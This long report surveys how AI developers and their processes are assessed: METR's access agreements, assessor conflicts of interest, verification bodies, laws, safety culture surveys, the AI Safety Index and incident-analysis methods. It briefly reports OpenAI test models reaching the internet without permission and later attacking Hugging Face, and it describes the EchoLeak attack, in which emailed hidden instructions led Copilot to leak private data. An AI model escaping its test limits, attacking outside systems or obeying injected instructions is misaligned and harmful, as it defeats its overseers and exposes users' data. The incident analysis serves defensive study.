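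Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could use in the public report. METR showed the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication and made small corrections, but they had no right to approve the text. Some earlier agreements had let companies approve METR's reports before publication.

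METR is unusually open about the weaknesses of this arrangement. Until it approved the use of its information, any company could withdraw without the public finding out. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise, three have serious weaknesses, and two of those three withdraw after reading their private reports. The public report then covers eight companies, one of which has a serious weakness, so the rate appears to be 12.5% when it is actually 30%. Requiring assessors to name every company that began the process would fix this, although fewer companies might then join.

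METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the report. It challenged redactions only if they seemed important enough, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and leaving out poorly supported claims is often good practice. But METR would have had less reason to make these choices if the companies had been required to take part.

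By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in donor commitments over six months, so its survival did not depend on any single company's fees. It still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

### Can a paid assessor be independent?

METR is unusual in refusing payment, and most assessors have to earn a living from their work. Credit rating agencies and financial auditors have long been paid by the companies they judge.

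Suppose an assessor finds a serious fault in a client's AI system. If she reports it, there is a 40% chance that the client will go elsewhere, costing her $3 million in future profit, an average loss of $1.2 million. If she leaves it out, there is a 5% chance that a scandal will cost her $10 million, an average loss of $500,000. She therefore loses less, on average, by keeping quiet. If a public body assigned her work and she could not lose the client, she would be better off reporting the fault, even if the client still paid the same fee. The main problem in this example is that the client chooses the assessor. An unpaid assessor who hopes to be invited back faces a similar choice, because reporting a fault could lose her future access.

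Clients can also get a favourable verdict from honest assessors by asking several and publishing only the best result. If three independent assessors would each wrongly approve a flawed system 20% of the time, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that this problem grows as products become more complex, because honest raters disagree more. The problem is likely to affect AI too, because assessors have few agreed methods.

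Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks that sold mortgage-backed securities paid the agencies that rated those securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Payment can't explain all of this, since many investors who had no fee to protect also misjudged the housing market. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) provides more direct evidence that as a third agency, Fitch, won more business, the two established agencies gave higher ratings and their ratings predicted defaults less well. More competition among AI assessors could likewise lower standards if developers choose between them.

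Companies pay their own financial auditors, but since 2002 US law has required a committee of outside directors to hire a listed company's auditor. The law also restricts the other services the auditor can sell to the company, and a public board inspects auditors' work. In 2023 the board found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinion in about 46% of the audits it inspected. It picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and an opinion based on too little evidence may still be right. The rules evidently don't guarantee good work, but the inspections let the public find out how often it falls short, whereas nobody regularly inspects the work of AI assessors.

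The best evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution as just within the limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

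The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. It is also easier to re-measure smoke than to check a judgement about whether a model might deceive people. But the result suggests that paid assessors can be honest if the organisations they assess neither choose them nor control their pay, and if someone checks their work.

### Independent verification organisations

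Kalkar and colleagues propose licensing expert bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check whether AI systems meet set requirements. A separate oversight body would decide who qualifies as an IVO and could withdraw that status.

Access would no longer depend on the company's goodwill. Suppose an IVO is assessing the supermarket chain's hiring program and asks the vendor for its training data. The oversight body checks that the request is proportionate. If the vendor objects, it must suggest an alternative, such as letting the assessors read the data on a secure computer that prevents copying. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration authority makes a binding decision. The IVO also asks the chain how many applications its recruiters open. If nobody has recorded this, the IVO can report that the evidence is insufficient, so neither the vendor nor the chain can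 pass the assessment by withholding information.

After the assessment, the company can correct faults or dispute the findings. The IVO retests any corrections, and a panel that took no part in the original assessment examines technical disputes. Unresolved faults and disputes stay on the record.

The full report would go to the company and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court if the company needs to take corrective action. The vendor and the chain would each get the findings relevant to them, without the other's secrets. Standards bodies and policymakers would get anonymised results from many assessments. The public would get a statement of what the IVO assessed, the overall result and its limits. This statement could be much less informative than the 91-page report on Hugging Face, so the system might give assessors more access and the public less detail.

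Kalkar and colleagues want to separate whoever pays from whoever evaluates, without making taxpayers pay. They propose a common fund like the one in the Gujarat experiment. The fund's administrator would choose the panel for a disputed finding, and a protected reserve would fund it, so a company could not pressure the panel by threatening to withhold a fee.

Evaluators can have conflicts of interest that don't involve money, because the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff. Evaluators and staff often know one another and have similar ideas about which risks matter, so they may share blind spots. The proposed remedies include training more evaluators, drawing them from more fields, and testing their skills independently, as forensic laboratories do. Kalkar and colleagues are also wary of a promise that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026 to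 place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators should see far more than a visitor does in six days, but there are already disputes over what they can publish. People who work beside a team every day may also find it harder to criticise that team.

Proposals also differ on liability. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, an IVO that mishandled confidential information could lose its status and face legal action. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Assessors could then criticise a powerful company without fearing a ruinous lawsuit, but people harmed by a careless assessment could not sue them. Connecticut's pilot scheme, which became law in May 2026, lets companies that pass an assessment use it as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason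 to volunteer for assessment, but also to look for a lenient assessor.

The system could be slow and expensive, because a single disputed assessment might involve an IVO, an oversight body, an arbitrator and a panel. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore reserve it for uses with serious risks. They acknowledge that much of the necessary structure and knowledge does not yet exist.

### A prototype for assessing the process

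An IVO would still need a method for examining how an organisation works. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a prototype. They distinguish an audit, which mainly examines a system's results after launch, from assurance, which also examines how people built and used the system and can begin much earlier. Their method has four parts:

1. A responsibility matrix shows how far each group should be involved at each stage, from deciding whether the system is worth building to monitoring it in use.
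2. An interview guide has separate questions for leaders, designers, developers, the staff who deploy the system, its users, and the people it affects. The assessor uses the answers to judge whether each group met its responsibilities.
3. A maturity matrix describes good practice at each stage. The assessor uses it to rate both the process and its results, drawing on the interviews and on evidence such as data, models and test results.
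4. A report template sets out the findings and recommends improvements.

Interviewing several groups allows an assessor to compare their answers. At the supermarket chain, the vendor might say that recruiters review the program's rankings before rejecting anyone, and the head of recruitment might believe it. But a recruiter might say that she opens only forty applications, and a rejected applicant might say that nobody told him about a program. An assessor who spoke only to the vendor would not learn that some applicants were rejected without a recruiter's review.

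The researchers tried the method on a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They report that it uncovered problems specific to each system. They also interviewed six people with practical experience of assurance, auditing or governance, who generally viewed the method favourably. The trials showed that assessors need to adapt the method to each organisation and that the timing of the assessment matters.

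This evidence is early, because the researchers applied their own method and the six experts judged how usable and effective it seemed without using it themselves. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown that a better process leads to a better system. A useful next trial would have two independent teams assess the same organisation and compare the problems they found. Different findings would mean that the ratings depend as much on the assessors as on the organisation.

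### What the law requires

Laws for the most advanced developers now require some internal governance and testing, but mostly leave outside review to the companies.

| Law | In force | Internal governance | Testing | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Mostly in a voluntary code, which asks companies to assign responsibility for serious risks | Developers must evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce serious risks | The European Commission can appoint experts and demand access to a model; the code asks for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
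| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers governance, and run an anonymous reporting channel | They must publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model | They must disclose how far outsiders took part, but need not use any |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | A published framework similar to California's | Similar to California's | Developers must describe their use of outsiders, but need not use any |

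The European Commission's power to demand access comes closest to what OpenAI's critics want, because developers must comply or risk a fine. The Commission has held this power only since August, so there is little evidence of how it will use it. The code that accompanies the Act allows a developer to go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The shortage of evaluators could make the second exception common.

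In the United States, transparency rules at least let readers notice when a developer used no outside assessors. But a developer can truthfully report that outsiders took part even if those outsiders had only two days and a narrow list of questions. Disclosures would be more useful if they included the terms of access, as the report on Hugging Face did.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets organisations apply for official status as IVOs but doesn't require developers to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Illinois passed SB 315 in July, which will require large frontier developers to have their catastrophic risk assessments independently audited every year from 2028. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months by organisations licensed by the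 Department of Commerce.

The Illinois law requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the developer, but it doesn't name a body to approve them. If developers choose their own auditors, an auditor may still have to worry about being hired again.

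## How organisational processes are assessed

An assessor with good access to a company still has to work out how it actually tests and releases its AI systems. She can ask staff, watch them work, read their files, score the company against a list of good practices, or work backwards from a failure. Each method can make a process look better than it is, and some can also make it look worse.

### Interviews and workplace observation

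Interviewers learn more by asking about particular events than by asking how things usually work. A recruiter at the supermarket chain will probably say yes if an assessor asks whether staff check the program's rankings. But if she asks which applications he opened last Tuesday and compares his answer with the software's log, she may find that he opened only the first forty. She should also choose the interviewees herself and interview them without their managers present, because companies tend to put forward people who know the official account of the process.

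Interviews can reveal reasons that a log can't, such as a shortage of time. But people forget things, protect colleagues and describe the procedure they think they should follow.

Interview-based descriptions of a process can be wrong or incomplete even after the interviewees have checked them. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, reconstructed the hiring procedures of two organisations from interviews, then asked the interviewees to correct the result. The corrected version for one organisation, a university, still misdescribed an existing control and left out informal cases that never went through the normal procedure. Opinions about whether a process works are even weaker evidence. For example, the people who told Hadley and colleagues that algorithm review boards work well had no clear threshold for success.

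An assessor who watches a release meeting may see that the committee spends four minutes on a sixty-page report, or that questions stop once the head of sales has spoken. People are unlikely to mention either in an interview. However, people behave better when they know someone is watching, and a meeting may only confirm what two executives had already agreed.

### Staff surveys of safety culture

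In a safety culture survey, assessors ask everyone at a company how far they agree with statements such as "I could delay a launch here without harming my career." A survey reaches far more people than interviews do, lets them answer anonymously, and can show that testers and managers see the company differently.

A survey can mislead when many employees don't answer it. At a firm with 200 employees, 120 might reply, and 108 of them (90%) might say they would feel safe reporting a concern. If none of the other 80 feels safe, the figure for the whole firm is 54%. The true figure is probably between 54% and 90%, because people who are afraid to report a concern may also be afraid to fill in the survey.

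Survey answers also depend on luck. In a 2010 meta-analysis of workplace studies, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate (its staff's shared view of how much it values safety) better than the climate predicted later injuries. An AI company may therefore score well because nothing has gone wrong yet. A survey will not reveal a danger that staff have come to accept. In Diane Vaughan's account, NASA's engineers thought they were handling the damaged O-rings properly, and they would probably have said so on a questionnaire.

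### Maturity models and ISO/IEC 42001

A maturity model describes levels of practice, often five, from improvised to routine and continually improved. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute popularised the idea around 1990 with a model that helped the US Defense Department judge software suppliers. The assessor checks evidence from documents and interviews against the description of each level, then rates each area of the organisation's work.

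The ratings show an organisation what to improve next, but their average can mislead. A company that scores 5 for documentation, training, data management and monitoring, and 1 for giving anyone the power to stop a system, averages 4.2. Yet its testing may have no effect on whether a system is launched. Maturity models also tend to favour large organisations, since a team of three may check one another's work thoroughly but score low because they don't write any of it down.

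Organisations can be certified for how they manage AI under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard requires an AI policy, named responsibilities, a way of assessing risks and effects on people, internal audits and regular management reviews. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping event logs, and an organisation may leave one out if it justifies the omission. A certification body first reads the organisation's documents, then interviews staff and checks a sample of records. Certificates usually last three years, with a smaller check every year.

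A certificate is evidence that an outsider found the procedures in use. It doesn't mean that any particular system is safe, because the standard sets no maximum error rate, and the organisation decides which activities the certificate covers and how much risk to accept. The vendor of the supermarket's hiring program could hold a certificate even if the program marked down people with career breaks, as long as the vendor had assessed and accepted that risk. The certificate also wouldn't cover how the chain's recruiters use the rankings. Kim and colleagues class the standard among tools that organisations mainly use to govern themselves. A buyer would learn more from the certificate's scope and the list of omitted controls than from the certificate alone.

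### The AI Safety Index

Public ratings can cover companies that would never give an assessor access. The best-known rating of AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

The index scores nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

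- Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside testers.
- Current harms covers results on safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks covers the companies' published policies on catastrophic risk.
- Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
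- Information sharing covers openness about models, incidents and lobbying.

Staff at the institute gathered public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven academics and policy specialists then graded the companies, each marking only the domains they knew about and deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

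| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
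| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Small differences between these scores mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C on a score of 2.28, just short of the 2.3 that a C+ is worth. Assuming four people graded a domain, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if two of them had graded it one step higher there.

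The index measures disclosure more than practice. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot check companies' claims, has to assume that official reports are true, and finds it hard to tell a company that does little from one that publishes little. Some indicators directly reward disclosure or public positions, such as answering the institute's survey or endorsing a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised.

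The current harms domain depends less on what companies say about themselves, because outsiders can run benchmarks on a model. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both did better than Meta in this domain, although Meta ranks above them overall. The domain also covers military work and incident handling, so benchmarks may not explain the whole difference.

Another way to check a grade is to compare it with events around the same time. OpenAI shared the top grade for risk assessment, based on evidence up to 3 June. In late May, a team inside OpenAI had seen models under test reaching the internet without permission, and in July the models attacked Hugging Face. The graders could not have known what the team had seen. But they did advise OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before using models widely inside the company, so the public evidence had given them some reason for concern.

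What a company discloses still partly reflects what it does, because a company with thorough tests usually gains by publishing them. Silence is therefore some evidence that a company's tests are weak, though less so in countries where companies customarily publish less. The institute gives graders a summary of Chinese regulation to help them allow for this difference.

The index is most reliable on companies' promises, because anyone can compare two versions of a published policy. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends that customers use the grades to judge how a supplier is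 governed, not to rank products. The grades would be more useful if the institute marked each piece of evidence as checked by an outsider, claimed by the company or unavailable.

### Tracing past releases through their files

An assessor with access to a company's records can reconstruct how it made earlier decisions. She picks past releases at random and builds a timeline of each from test logs, software changes, emails and minutes. She then checks when the company set its criteria, which results existed when it approved the release, who objected, and what changed in response. If the bank's committee approved its loan model on 3 June and the tests on young firms finished on 10 June, the committee decided without those results, even if the minutes suggest otherwise.

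An assessor should draw the sample of releases from the record of what went live, because a list of approvals leaves out anything that bypassed the committee. Microsoft's reported trial of GPT-4 in India would not have been on such a list. Ten releases may be enough to find a common problem. If one release in five bypassed the committee, a random sample of ten would have an 89% chance of including at least one that did (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

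Files can show that a report existed before a decision, but not that anyone read it. If two managers settle an argument by phone, the files contain no record of it, and staff who expect an assessor may write their emails with her in mind. She also knows how each release turned out, which can make an ordinary doubt in an old email look like a clear warning. A colleague could reduce this effect of hindsight by removing everything written after the approval from the file before giving it to her.

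### A board that has approved everything

Files can be hard to interpret even when they are complete. If a review board has approved all 30 systems it considered, it may be approving them without real scrutiny, or it may be strict and the teams may fix faults before the review.

If the board refuses a share r of the systems it receives, and each decision is independent, the chance of 30 approvals in a row is (1 − r)³⁰. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 9.5%, so 30 straight approvals give a 95% upper bound of roughly 10% on the board's refusal rate. A board that refuses one system in twenty has a 21% chance of approving 30 in a row.

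More approvals would lower the bound without settling which explanation is right, but other records can separate the two.

| Record | Rubber stamp | Strict board with careful teams |
|---|---|---|
| Changes requested | Few, mostly to wording | Some, to the tests or the system |
| Delays | Launch dates hardly ever move because of the board | Some dates move while teams gather evidence |
| Withdrawn proposals | Hardly any | Some, after early talks with the board |
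| Deliberately flawed submissions | The board approves most | The board refuses most |

A board's rejection rate can understate its influence if it leaves out withdrawn proposals. Suppose a board rejected none of the 30 proposals it reviewed, but teams dropped eight others after hearing what it would ask. The board in effect stopped 8 of 38, or 21%. The assessor has to ask why each team withdrew, since some may have run out of money. Early drafts are also useful evidence because they show what teams fixed before the meeting.

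The most direct way to test a review board is to give it deliberately flawed proposals. Someone outside the board writes a realistic proposal with a serious fault, submits it with the others, and makes sure that nobody can release the system if the board approves it. If a strict board catches 80% of such faults and a board that approves almost everything catches 10%, the strict board would miss the faults in all three of three flawed proposals only 0.8% of the time, compared with 73% for the other board.

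The result of testing a board with deliberately flawed proposals depends on the faults chosen. A board may easily spot a missing signature but overlook a misleading measure of accuracy. Members may also resent the deception, so it would be sensible to tell them that flawed proposals will arrive during the year, but not when. That warning may make them more careful, which would improve the reviews but make the measurement slightly less accurate.

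### Causal analysis of incidents

After an incident, investigators can work backwards to its causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for doing this when the incident involves AI that acts with some autonomy. The framework sorts causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools the agent could use and the information it received. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out an action. The term doesn't imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

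They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private information without the user doing anything. The system factor was that the surrounding software failed to filter out the instructions or block the reply. The contextual factor was a malicious email in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is uncertain, because Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for the user's, or recognised that they were not and obeyed anyway.

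The two possibilities probably need different fixes, and public information isn't enough to determine which is right. Investigators would need the agent's activity logs (including its written reasoning), documentation of the system, and details of its tools. Companies may already have deleted the logs. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, longer if it detected a breach of its rules, and not at all for some approved customers. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer if an agent does risky work such as handling money.

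The framework's list of causes leaves out organisational influences and poor supervision, which is a large gap when judging an organisation. Both are among the four levels of causes in the aviation accident classification system it borrows from. Investigators using the framework to study the Hugging Face attack would look at the models' training, tools and decisions, but would have no category for the staff's decision to restart the test.

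CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory, covers such decisions. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed it on the principle that accidents happen when the controls meant to keep a system safe don't work. These controls include managers, rules and regulators as well as equipment. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, human error is "a symptom, not a cause", and an investigator who looks for someone to blame will miss the reasons behind it.

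A CAST investigation has five steps:

1. The investigators define the loss and list the events that led to it, without blaming anyone.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back.
3. For each person or body in it, they record its safety responsibilities, what it did or failed to do, what it believed, and why its decisions seemed reasonable at the time.
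4. They look for problems that affect several parts at once, such as poor communication, tight budgets or gradual change.
5. They recommend improvements to the structure.

An investigator applying CAST to OpenAI would ask why restarting the test on 7 July seemed safe to whoever approved it. That person probably hadn't received the earlier reports about the models' message board, so the investigator would recommend changing how reports are passed on rather than dismissing the person, because a replacement would be equally uninformed.

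CAST is currently used well beyond engineering failures. A May 2025 study on a list kept by MIT examined harmful behaviour among sailors during long ship overhauls and found faults in resources, planning, oversight and feedback. Another study on the list examines the US Department of Veterans Affairs' troubled introduction of new patient-records software.

CAST relies on people giving honest accounts of what they believed, and they may have persuaded themselves of a flattering version. With enough context, nearly any decision can seem reasonable, even a reckless one. CAST can also produce dozens of recommendations without showing which matters most. Investigations usually start from an accident, so they don't show how often the same conditions did no harm. The investigation of Uber's fatal crash found that managers rarely checked footage of the operators, but only a comparison with other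 companies could show how unusual that was.

### Looking for unfairness before it happens

Analysts can use hazard analysis to examine similar questions before anyone is harmed. Broccia and colleagues adapted it from safety engineering to look for unfairness in a whole procedure, including the parts that people carry out. Analysts map the procedure and mark each step where someone could be treated unfairly. They then rate each hazard by its impact and likelihood, and propose a change to prevent or detect it.

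The researchers tried this on hiring at a European machinery maker with about 2,000 staff and a school of a Swiss university with about 150. One manager at the company and two at the school described how hiring worked. Two researchers then marked up printed diagrams separately, compared notes and agreed on a final list.

The assessments listed 15 hazards at the company and 14 at the school. Many did not involve AI, such as job descriptions written to suit a favourite candidate and tired reviewers judging later applications differently. At the school, staff could use a language model to write interview questions, which might help candidates who had practised with the same model.

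The researchers worked separately, and only seven of the company's 15 hazards and six of the school's 14 were found by both. This overlap gives a rough estimate of how many they missed. At the company, one researcher found 9 hazards and the other 13. If their searches were independent and every hazard was equally easy to find, the total would be about 9 × 13 / 7 ≈ 17, so they missed about two. The same calculation for the school gives 9 × 11 / 6 = 16.5, two or three more than they found. These estimates are probably too low, because the researchers used the same diagrams and could have missed the same hazards.

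The managers thought most of the hazards were realistic, but they corrected some. The researchers had written that nobody at the school was responsible for checking that each hiring followed the procedure. One manager replied that she did this for professorships and could withhold approval. At the company, the manager agreed that a CV's layout could sway reviewers but rejected a standard application form, because it would make the first contact with candidates too impersonal.

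In the study, the method produced a list that three experienced managers found useful. The study provides no evidence that hiring became fairer, because neither organisation made the proposed changes as part of it. The researchers had helped to develop the method and didn't test whether their risk ratings were reliable. No job applicants took part, though they might have named hazards that neither the researchers nor the managers could see.

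### Why the evidence on harm is thin

Most assessments assume that a better process leads to fewer harms. Kim and colleagues call this premise widely accepted and say that testing it would take long studies in several fields. The premise is plausible, but there are four obstacles to proving it.

Organisations choose their own processes, which can bias comparisons between them. US hospitals that check their models tend to have more money, and might have better results even without the checks. The bias can also make procedures look less effective than they are, because a company with dangerous products, or one that has just had an accident, may adopt the most procedures.

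Serious harms are also rare. If 2% of releases cause serious harm and a better process halves that rate, researchers would need about 2,300 releases with each process to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. No AI developer has made that many major releases.

The third obstacle is secrecy. Outsiders can't count incidents that companies keep to themselves, and near misses are even less likely to become public.

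Careful organisations notice a larger share of their own mistakes, so they can record more incidents than careless ones even when they have fewer. If a careful firm has ten incidents and notices 80% of them, it records eight. A careless firm that has twenty and notices 20% records four, so it looks twice as safe. Amy Edmondson found something like this in a 1996 study of drug errors in eight hospital units. Units whose nurses thought more highly of their managers had higher recorded error rates, apparently because the nurses were more willing to report mistakes.

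### Studies that could do better

Research on surgical checklists shows the limits of before-and-after comparisons. Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues (2009) found that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced a checklist. When David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, where checklists had become mandatory, the rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff in Ontario may have ticked the boxes without changing how they worked, or other improvements may have contributed to the fall in the first study. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations.

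Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) used a stronger design in Norway, introducing the checklist to different surgical teams in a random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. A hospital group could introduce local validation of its AI alerts in the same way, starting with ten of its forty hospitals and adding ten more every three months. Choosing the order at random would address selection bias, and comparing hospitals in the same months would account for general improvements. Outside reviewers could read a random sample of patients' records at all forty hospitals, without knowing which had started, to keep better reporting from distorting the result.

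Researchers can plant faults when real ones are too rare to compare review processes. If one process catches 50% of planted faults and another catches 80%, testing each on about 36 faults would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Catching planted faults doesn't necessarily prevent harm, so researchers would also have to check that reviewers who catch more of them also catch more real faults.

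There are too few frontier developers to divide into groups, but a single company could randomly choose which of its medium-risk releases get a second, independent review, then have outsiders test all of them. Researchers could also study the effects of new rules, although governments rarely introduce rules in a way that helps them do so. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given every frontier developer until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Because the deadline is the same for everyone, researchers will have no unaudited group for comparison. The auditors may also uncover incidents that would previously have gone unrecorded. Staggering the deadlines by a few months, in a random order, would have allowed a comparison, but with so few companies, researchers could have detected only a large effect.
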